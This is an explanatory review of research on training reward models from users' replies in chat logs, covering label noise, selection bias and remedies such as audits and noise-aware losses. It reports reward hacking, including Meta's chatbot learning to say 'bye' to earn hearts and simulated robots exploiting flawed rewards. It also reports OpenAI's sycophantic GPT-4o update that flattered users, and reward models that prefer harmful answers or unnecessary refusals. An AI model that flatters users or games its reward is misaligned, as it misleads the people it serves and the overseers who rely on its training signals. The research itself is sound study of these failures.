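Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on about 186,000 responses with labelled reactions. They removed the neutral ones and numbered the rest from 1 to 4: Explicit Rejection, Error Correction, Positive Engagement and Explicit Satisfaction. WildReward predicts the reaction from the conversation and the response, without using the user's reply, so it can score responses that no user has commented on. Pang and colleagues' classifiers made similar predictions for small talk, but with only two outcomes.

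WildReward estimates three probabilities, *P*(*y* > *k*) for *k* = 1, 2 and 3, where *y* is the level of the reaction. They are the chances that the reaction is better than a rejection, better than an error correction, and better than positive engagement. Training minimises the loss

−Σₖ [ 1(*y* > *k*) log *P*(*y* > *k*) + (1 − 1(*y* > *k*)) log(1 − *P*(*y* > *k*)) ],

where 1(*y* > *k*) is 1 if the labelled reaction was above level *k* and 0 otherwise. The score of a response is

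*R* = 1 + *P*(*y* > 1) + *P*(*y* > 2) + *P*(*y* > 3).

Suppose the three probabilities for a response are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Its score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6, a little closer to Positive Engagement than to Error Correction. If the user showed positive engagement, the loss is −(log 0.9 + log 0.6 + log 0.9), or about 0.72. It would be 1.13 if the user had corrected an error and 3.32 if they had rejected the response. The loss is therefore larger when the prediction is further off, which wouldn't necessarily happen if the four levels were unrelated categories.

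Peng and colleagues point out that this kind of training, called ordinal regression, doesn't require the levels to be equally far apart. But the score spaces them equally, because each threshold adds at most one point. Moving from rejection to error correction counts as much as moving from engagement to satisfaction, although nothing in users' replies shows that those steps are equal.

The researchers compared WildReward with eight other reward models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. In most of these tests, a reward model must pick the better of two responses. The figures are percentages.

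| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward led on two of the seven tests, which is respectable for a small model trained without annotated pairs. Its best result was on the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model scores a correct response higher than a wrong one with a more impressive style. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. Another possible reason is that gpt-oss-120b, which labelled the replies, could judge the response directly when the user's message was unclear, so WildReward may have learned some of its accuracy from that model rather than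 from users.

The scores are also well calibrated. After a simple adjustment, WildReward's confidence on the normal part of RM-Bench differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, an older reward model. WildReward scored the two replies more than 0.2 apart in about half of the comparisons, and it was right in 87% of those. A developer could use its scores for those comparisons and send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

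Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from another dataset. During training, the current version of Llama generated eight responses to each prompt, WildReward scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for DPO. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM replaced WildReward. The largest gains were 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 7.8 on Arena-Hard. Gains on tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions ranged from 0.9 to 4.3 points.

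Choosing pairs from four responses written before training raised the average only to 58.6. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a growing mismatch between the stored responses and what the model would write as it changes. Having fewer candidates may also have contributed.

Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even when the benchmark and model have the same names. Before further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 33.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0 in this study but 20.9 in Jin's, which used a different judge.

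Both groups found that feedback is more useful when it comes from more people. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with a similar amount from only 10, and Peng and colleagues got better reward models when they increased the number of users tenfold without adding data.

### Comparing predictions with and without the reply

Kleine Buening and colleagues don't label replies at all. They rely on the fact that a language model can often write a better response once it has the user's complaint. For every token in a logged response, they calculate its probability twice. One calculation uses only the conversation up to the response. The other adds the user's next message to the prompt, described as a future message that should guide the answer. The training signal for token *i* is the log-ratio

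*A*ᵢ = log [ π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ],

where *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the response before token *i*. Training makes tokens with a positive log-ratio more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." To use invented numbers, suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.60 without the objection and 0.03 with it. The comma's log-ratio is log(0.03 / 0.60), or about −3.0, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.80, its log-ratio is +0.13. A single negative reward for the whole response would also have penalised the correct word.

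This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own output under better conditions. On average, the updates have the same effect as minimising

Σᵢ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π(· | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Each update treats the distribution with the reply as fixed and moves the other towards it.

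Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If users reply in a certain idealised way and the model updates its predictions by Bayes' rule, the expected log-ratio for a whole response equals the user's hidden reward minus log *Z*(*x*, *y*). But *Z* depends on the response too, so a higher log-ratio needn't mean a higher reward. Bayes' rule could even favour a response the user disliked. A complaint about wordiness is more likely after a wordy response, so it should make a wordy response more probable in hindsight. In practice, the method depends on the model following the prompt's instruction to treat the complaint as advice.

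The researchers trained four models on about 50,000 interactions from WildFeedback, which Shi and colleagues selected from WildChat. The table gives the models' scores before and after this training. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as word limits. One Arena-Hard column covers mathematics and coding, and the other covers creative writing.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, mathematics and coding | Arena-Hard, creative | MMLU-Pro |
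|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The only clear loss was 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B on mathematics and coding. Many of the gains were small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the improvements there amounted to one to seven more correct answers.

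Many of the logged responses came from older and weaker models. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate them directly lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the method's success didn't come simply from copying them.

These results depend partly on labels, because GPT-4o selected the conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeated the training of Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat of the same size. Without GPT-4o's selection, the gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4 and the gain on IFEval from 1.1 to 0.6, while the score for mathematics and coding fell by 0.6 instead of rising by 1.5.

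### Irrelevant replies and optional requests

Most replies in a random sample contain no feedback, so it matters how the method handles them. Kleine Buening and colleagues calculated log-ratios for follow-ups unrelated to the response. In one example, the user asks for an email to a teammate and then for the product of 27 and 4. The log-ratios were close to zero throughout the email, so training on this exchange would barely change the model. By contrast, a request to rewrite an email in a formal tone produced strongly negative values for words such as "Hey" and "Quick".

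Some irrelevant follow-ups produced weakly positive values, especially for tokens the model had been unsure of. Each effect is tiny, but irrelevant follow-ups are very common, so together the effects could reinforce whatever the model happened to write. The researchers show the results in coloured diagrams of at most a few dozen examples and don't measure the total effect.

A follow-up that adds a new preference is harder to handle than a change of subject. If a user asks for a lasagne recipe and then writes "make it vegan", the reply is relevant and the model can easily act on it. The log-ratios would probably penalise the beef, and the model would learn to suggest vegan lasagne to people who hadn't asked for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the formal-tone request to make the model more formal in future work emails, which is an improvement only if most users want that.

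In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) address this problem by splitting each reply into parts. A "fix" is something that any good response to the original request needed, a "spec" is an optional refinement, and the rest gives the model nothing definite to learn. They use self-distillation on the fixes to change the model's default behaviour. They train a separate add-on on the specs, and it determines whether each new response is worth refining.

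They had Qwen3-8B split replies from Peng's dataset into parts, and it classed 19% as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as neither, a group that presumably includes plain praise. Peng and colleagues had already removed neutral replies, so even among replies labelled as feedback, relatively few parts identified a fault that the model should always avoid.

Li and colleagues also compared several training methods on MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback. The figures are average scores out of 100.

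| | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Imitating preferred responses | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Kleine Buening's method | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Li's method | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Kleine Buening's method hardly helped one model and slightly harmed the other. The comparison favours Li's method, since its developers also set up the rivals. But when they also used the refinements to change Ministral's default behaviour, its score fell from 53.2 to 51.1, which supports separating the parts.

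Simulated feedback is much easier to learn from. A language model judged the first feedback in each task to be relevant, specific and usable in 97% of MemoryBench tasks, where users are simulated, but in only 50% of tasks from Peng's dataset, where they are real. Results with simulated users therefore probably overstate what the same method would achieve on a real log. This also applies to Kleine Buening's personalisation experiments, in which Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results. After 50 interactions, Qwen3-4B had adapted to the simulated user's preferred style and beat the original model in over 85% of comparisons.

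Other researchers doubt that self-distillation teaches reasoning well. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that its gains in coding didn't carry over to new problems. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares it with GRPO, a method that rewards a model for correct final answers. After training on mathematics, one version of Olmo 3 scored higher with GRPO on all eight tests, but the results for another version were mixed. Both papers gave the model correct solutions rather than users' replies, so they don't directly test learning from feedback, but they weaken the assumption that a model with better information will reliably correct its own mistakes.

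### Combining rewards with advice

"Thanks, looks good" contains a verdict but no advice, while "you should have checked the file first" contains both. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, use a separate judge model to extract each kind of information. The judge votes several times on whether a reply implies success (+1), failure (−1) or neither (0), and the majority becomes the reward. If the reply also contains a useful correction, the judge writes it as a short hint. The model then compares its token probabilities with and without the hint, much as in Kleine Buening's method. The total loss is a weighted sum,

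*L* = *w*₁ *L*(reward) + *w*₂ *L*(hint).

Far more replies get a reward than a hint, but a hint shows which words to change. If the judge writes several hints, training uses the one that gives the model predictions that overlap most with its current ones. This makes training more stable, but it could also favour the hint that changes the model least. In simulations with users from different professions, the model adapted to each user's preferences within about ten sessions.

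*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) instead keeps a record of what each user seems to want and includes it in both calculations, so only the user's next message differs between them. This should help the model learn when a preference applies rather than adopting it for everyone.

### What a wrong label does

Suppose a user gets a good lasagne recipe, asks "can I freeze it?", and a classifier labels the question as a complaint. With filtered fine-tuning, this mistake only loses one training example, because the method discards negative cases. Labelling a complaint as praise is worse, since it trains the model to repeat a bad response. Chen and colleagues' method therefore needs high precision for positive feedback but can tolerate missing many positive cases.

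WildReward learns from both kinds of label and has no later step that compares the response with an alternative. The false complaint would train it to score good recipes lower, and those scores would then affect training on requests that the user never made. Peng and colleagues have to remove mistakes before training, so they instructed their labelling model to mark doubtful replies as neutral.

Researchers get another chance to catch the mistake when they rewrite the response. The new recipe might include a line on freezing, which would do little harm. If the new recipe were worse than the original, Jin's filter would discard the pair. But a filter can't recover complaints that the classifier missed, and it can let through a vegan recipe that is as good as the original but that the user didn't ask for in the first request.

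Kleine Buening's method uses no label, but the model still has to interpret the question. If it treats the question as a hint about what the recipe should have contained, training will favour recipes with storage advice. A misreading is also harder to find, because it is spread over hundreds of token probabilities rather than recorded in one label that a person could check. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell honest feedback from an attempt to manipulate the model, so praise could reinforce a response that broke the rules.

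## How do mislabelled replies distort the learned reward?

Labelling errors spread evenly across all responses usually make a reward model less confident without changing which responses it scores higher. Errors concentrated on one kind of response can reverse the ranking, and more data doesn't help. In one published case, whether a reward model usually scored proper refusals above harmful answers depended on how 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000 were treated. A reward model can also go wrong when every label is accurate, because users sometimes reward things other than quality.

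### Errors that are equally common for every response

Let *p* be the true chance that a response deserves the label "good". Suppose the labelling process marks a share *a* of bad responses as good and a share *b* of good responses as bad, whatever the request. A response can then get a good label either because it is good and the label is right, or because it is bad and the label is wrong. The observed chance of a good label is

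*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

This is a straight line with slope 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* + *b* is below 1, a response with a higher *p* also has a higher *q*, so the ranking stays the same. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the labels contain no information, and if it is above 1, the ranking is reversed.

If a classifier finds 60% of complaints and wrongly flags 10% of other replies, and a researcher counts every unflagged reply as a sign of a good response, then *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.1 and the slope is 0.5. Two responses with true chances of 0.9 and 0.5 would appear to have chances of 0.85 and 0.65. Their order is still right, but the difference between them has halved, so measuring it takes roughly four times as many examples.

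With preference pairs, the only labelling mistake is to mark the wrong response as better. If this happens in a share *e* of pairs, a true preference of *p* appears as *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the two responses' scores differ by log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The table shows the effect of these errors when 80% of people truly prefer one response.

| Share of pairs flipped | Observed preference | Score gap |
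|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Mislabelled replies also make the reward gaps inconsistent with one another. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. The two gaps of 1.39 add up to 2.77, so 94% should prefer A to C. With the labels on 20% of pairs flipped, the two smaller gaps add up to 1.51, but the gap between A and C is only 1.18. No set of scores fits these figures exactly, so the reward model can only approximate them, but it can still rank A first and C last.

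Smaller gaps between the rewards for better and worse responses weaken the training that follows. Developers usually train a model to raise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of the model writing the better response rather than the worse one by e^(gap/β). With β at 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 4, and a gap of 0.75 multiplies them by 2.1. Developers can partly compensate by lowering β.

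### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept 92 to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback and on votes from Chatbot Arena. They kept 85 to 94% on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, and 79 to 93% on HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' choices.

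Shen and colleagues conclude that flipping has no effect until it reaches 30 to 40% of labels. This overstates how well reward models tolerate wrong labels, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave 55%, which is barely better than guessing. Still, accuracy fell much less than you might expect from the number of wrong labels. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback this reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model had been overconfident.

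Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, with labels that also recorded how strongly people preferred a response, on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. They either replaced labels with random ones or shifted them by one point. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Share of labels changed | Random replacement | Shift by one point |
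|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| 50% | 75.7 | 82.9 |
| 75% | 72.2 | 80.8 |
| 100% | 53.2 | 84.6 |

Random replacement is milder than flipping, because only three of the seven points lie on the opposite side of the scale. Replacing 75% of labels reverses about 32% of the preferences and turns another 11% into ties. The score of 72.2, or 86% of the original accuracy, is therefore broadly consistent with Shen's results. The model trained entirely on shifted labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on clean labels, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

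The results for shifted labels are partly reassuring for WildReward, which learns from four ordered levels of user reaction. If a labelling model confuses an outright rejection with an error correction, the label is only one level off. Confusing an error correction with positive engagement is also a one-level mistake, but it turns a complaint into praise. A one-point shift on Afsharrad and colleagues' scale can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

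### When the errors depend on the response

Now suppose a user asks for something harmful and the chatbot rightly refuses. The true chance that the refusal is good is 0.9, but users complain about 90% of good refusals, and the labels mark those refusals as bad. Here *b* is 0.9 and *a* is 0, so the observed chance of a good label is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

Another chatbot gives the harmful answer. The answer's true chance of being good is 0.1, but 70% of bad answers of this kind get a good label because they please the person who asked. With *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0, the observed chance of a good label is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. A reward model trained on these labels will score the harmful answer far above the refusal.

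*a* + *b* is below 1 for both responses, but this preserves the ranking only when both have the same *a* and the same *b*. More data makes the problem worse in one respect, because the estimates get closer to 0.09 and 0.73.

An overall error rate can easily hide the problem. Suppose 1% of the examples in a dataset are proper refusals, and 90% of those are mislabelled, along with 5% of all other examples. The overall error rate is 5.9%, only slightly above the 5% it would be without the refusals.

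Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, describe the same effect in terms of the training loss. If ρ(*x*) is the chance that the label for input *x* is wrong, the expected loss is

E[ (1 − ρ(*x*)) × loss against the true label + ρ(*x*) × loss against a wrong label ].

With good and bad as the only labels, the wrong one dominates wherever ρ(*x*) exceeds one half, however low the average is.

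Pan and colleagues also used an automatic tool, Cleanlab, to flag suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The last two figures are probably high because those datasets record which of two responses people preferred, while Pan and colleagues score each response separately, and the losing response in a pair may still be good. The figures can't be simple error rates, because a dataset with 48% of its labels flipped at random would be almost useless.

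### The 572 refusals

The clearest evidence from a real chat log comes from WildReward. Peng and colleagues retrained its 4-billion-parameter model without the 572 corrections that gpt-oss-120b had made to complaints about justified refusals, then compared it with the original on RM-Bench. The right choice is to refuse a sensitive request on the benchmark's refusal questions and to answer a harmless one on its ordinary safety questions. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

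| Training data | Refusals | Ordinary requests | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4 | 72.0 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 |
| Without the refusal corrections | 28.5 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 |
| Without the additional positive examples | 68.3 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 |
| Without either | 39.7 | 95.5 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 |

An accuracy of 28.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Without the corrections, WildReward usually scored the harmful answer above the refusal, the reversal the formula predicts. Its accuracy in chat, mathematics and code barely changed, so a developer who checked only those subjects would have missed the problem.

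The same bias explains the 97.0% on ordinary requests, because a reward model that nearly always prefers an answer to a refusal will do very well when answering is right. The corrections reduced that bias but overshot, and the finished model wrongly preferred a refusal in 28% of ordinary cases, up from 3%. Peng and colleagues discuss only the gain on refusals.

The corrections raised the average of the two accuracy figures from 62.8% to 81.2%. But sensitive requests are much rarer than ordinary ones in most uses of a chatbot. If a harmful answer and an unnecessary refusal are equally bad, the corrections are worthwhile only when at least 29% of the comparisons involve a request the chatbot should refuse. In practice, one harmful answer may do more damage than many unnecessary refusals, so a developer has to decide how to weigh them.

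The 572 labels make up only 0.3% of the dataset, but they can matter a lot because refusals are rare and tend to use the same few phrases. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both main logs. If that also holds for WildReward's data, it contains fewer than 5,600 refusals, and the 572 are at least a tenth of them.

The experiment has weaknesses. Peng and colleagues say that they removed the 572 corresponding examples, but also that this left valid refusals with negative labels, which would be a different test. They also report only one figure for each version, and removing the additional positive examples, which have no obvious link to safety, cut accuracy on refusals by 22 points. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though a swing of 62 points is unlikely to be chance.

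### Feedback that users never give

Missing feedback can distort a reward in the same way as wrong labels. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers signals such as copying a response. Suppose a user copies a response only if they like it and are inclined to copy that kind of response. If *p* is the chance that they like it and *t* is the chance that they would then copy it, the observed chance of a copy is *pt*.

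People often copy factual answers into a document but seldom copy small talk. Suppose a factual answer has *p* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.5, while a friendly chat response has *p* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.1. Users will copy the factual answer 30% of the time and the better-liked chat response 9% of the time. A developer who treats every uncopied response as bad has labels with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 − *t*, so the error rate depends on the kind of response, which statisticians call *selection bias*.

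The researchers' correction, ImplicitRM, estimates *p* and *t* with two small neural networks. For an uncopied response, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

*p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*).

This is 0.89 for the chat response and 0.43 for the factual answer. Training then treats the uncopied chat response as 89% good and 11% bad, updates both networks, recalculates these shares and repeats.

To test this, the researchers took three datasets with explicit ratings and hid some of the positive ones. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that the predicted scores explain.

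| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best of the other corrections | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain comes from not treating missing feedback as a bad rating, and several older methods don't do that either. The correction matters less when users give more feedback. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of liked responses with visible feedback rose from 10% to 90%.

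Real logs reveal only the product *pt*, so a well-liked response that people seldom copy (*p* = 0.9, *t* = 0.1) looks the same as a disliked one that the few users who like it nearly always copy (*p* = 0.1, *t* = 0.9). Wang and colleagues prove that their correction is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the estimated chances of liking and copying are already right. The networks have to separate the two using whatever patterns are easiest to learn. Explicit ratings from a random sample of users would be more reliable training data. The method also assumes that every copy signals approval, but a user may copy faulty code to show a colleague what went wrong.

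Written replies are subject to the same bias. Suppose users like 80% of responses about both code and history, and 2% of satisfied users say so. Dissatisfied users complain 30% of the time about code, because they can see that it fails, but only 5% of the time about history, because they can't easily check the answer. Then 21% of the reactions to code responses will be positive, compared with 62% for history. Dropping silent and neutral cases, as Peng and colleagues do, avoids labelling them bad but doesn't remove this difference. The ranking is reliable only if the ratio between satisfied users' chance of praising and dissatisfied users' chance of complaining is the same for every kind of response.

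### How optimisation enlarges the errors

A reward model can have high average accuracy even if it badly overrates a few unusual responses. Training a chatbot to maximize the reward model's scores then makes those responses more common.

A reward model's rare mistake can affect most of a chatbot's responses when it chooses each one from many candidates. Suppose one response in 100 has a flaw that the reward model scores above everything else. If the chatbot writes a single response, the flaw appears 1% of the time. If it writes eight and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, the flaw appears in 7.7% of the chosen responses. With 100 candidates, the figure is 63%.

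In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated robots. They trained reward models on up to 52,326 comparisons between recorded movements, then trained robots to maximise the learned reward. For comparison, they trained other robots on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
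|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon backwards, which usually brought it closer to the mouth. The trained robot carried on past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head. The learned reward was higher for this behaviour than for successful feeding, so the fault lay in the reward, not the robot's training.

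Wrong labels made this worse. When Tien and colleagues flipped 10% of the preferences, the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the robots' performance collapsed. Performance collapsed similarly when a simulated user declined to compare two movements that were both bad, even though the reward model was at least as accurate as with perfect feedback. That simulated user resembles a chatbot user who leaves without complaining.

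Shen's finding that accuracy survives a lot of random label flipping is therefore less reassuring than it seems. A fixed test measures accuracy only on the kinds of response in the dataset, and optimisation can lead to other kinds. The robots' reward models were tiny networks, though, and the comparison with language models is loose. Peng and colleagues improved Llama's results by training it against WildReward, so training on a noisy reward can still work.

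### Accurate labels of the wrong thing

A complaint about a proper refusal is a wrong label if the label is meant to measure quality, but a correct one if the developer only wants to know whether users complained. Much feedback is ambiguous in this way, so a developer can remove every labelling error and still train on the wrong target.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used heart-shaped "Love" reactions to responses from Meta's chatbot. Users choose to give each reaction, so there is almost nothing to mislabel, but only about 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart, using a million examples, 100,000 of which had one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

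They then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model, not from these users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
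| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 responses, but it is too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The intervals for both gains are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if every prompt were independent, though the same user can send many.

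The model learned to say goodbye because responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart in the training data. People tend to react at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the hearts were genuine but often went to farewells that hadn't made the conversation good. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting with a farewell, and the version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

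Users often thank the assistant when they are about to leave, so thanks in a chat log could mislead a reward model in the same way. Hearts were also most common for subjects such as companionship and personal writing. The largest gains in live use came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and the main change was a more cheerful tone.

Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes penalised valid refusals too. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a simple safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. Safety scores still fell a little in both trained versions.

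OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update, released on 25 April, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to a follow-up post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes weakened the influence of the main reward.

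In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who gives flattering advice a thumbs-up has probably enjoyed it, so the label is accurate, but it doesn't record whether the advice served them well a week later. Meta's controlled comparison is stronger evidence than OpenAI's after-the-fact diagnosis that rewarding users' approval can cause such changes. According to both accounts, approval needs a strong counterweight.

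### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to discard doubtful replies, as Peng and colleagues do. This removes many misread follow-up questions but doesn't help with refusals, because a user angered by a refusal usually makes the anger clear. It can also add selection bias if a larger share of replies is discarded on some topics than on others.

*Label smoothing* makes every label less certain. For a pair in which the reward model gives the marked response a probability *P* of being better, the loss becomes

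−(1 − α) log *P* − α log(1 − *P*).

With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest when *P* is 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. This stops the reward model from becoming extremely confident about a label that may be wrong. But the formula also equals the average loss from flipping a share α of the labels at random, so smoothing shrinks the gaps further and can't restore a ranking that mislabelled refusals have reversed.

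Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, combined smoothing with a search for bad labels. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and measured how much higher the models scored the preferred response than the rejected one, on average, in each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average. GPT-4's labels matched the original ones for 16% of the 500 validation pairs with the lowest gaps, compared with 96% of the 500 with the highest. Flipping the labels of the training pairs with the lowest gaps improved the reward model.

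This works well for scattered mistakes, which contradict the rest of the data, but it should fail for consistent ones. If nearly every refusal has a bad label, all ten models will learn that refusals are bad, and a correctly labelled refusal will look mislabelled.

A *noise-aware loss* includes the error rates in training. The reward model fits *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* to the labels, rather than *p* alone, so that *p* can recover the true chance. In the refusal example, this turns the observed 0.09 back into 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9 and the observed 0.73 into (0.73 − 0.7) / 0.3 = 0.1, which restores the right order. But it needs separate error rates for refusals and harmful answers, because a single pair of rates for the whole dataset would leave the order reversed.

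Even with the right rates, dividing by 0.1 multiplies any sampling error by ten, so an observed chance of 0.09 with a margin of 0.02 becomes 0.9 with a margin of 0.2. When most of a group's labels are wrong, relabelling or discarding them is safer than correcting for the errors.

Pan and colleagues compared many such methods on datasets to which they had added wrong labels. One of them, F-correction, assumes that the error rates depend only on the true label, while ILDE lets them vary with the input. Their own method, SelectiveRM, discards labels that disagree with those of similar responses. The table gives R².

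| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| F-correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Methods that allow for varying error rates did clearly better. The gains were smaller when the researchers used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B. SelectiveRM raised that model's safety score on HarmBench from 0.727 to 0.745. SelectiveRM works best when the developer knows roughly what share of the labels to discard. Like the vote of ten models, it relies on wrong labels standing out from their neighbours. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when errors form a consistent pattern, as they do in complaints about refusals.

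That leaves targeted audits, in which people check labels in groups where errors are probably common. A random sample of 1,000 replies would include fewer than 30 that follow a refusal, and even fewer that complain about one. Checking 200 complaints about refusals would take less work and reveal much more about how those complaints are mislabelled. Other groups worth checking separately are praise for answers to harmful requests, complaints about facts that users can't easily verify, and thanks at the end of a conversation.

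The 572 corrections came from an automated audit of this kind, and their effect on refusals is strong evidence for the approach. But the audit examined only complaints, so praise for harmful answers stayed in the data. Accuracy on ordinary requests also fell, which is a reason to test for the opposite mistake after every correction.

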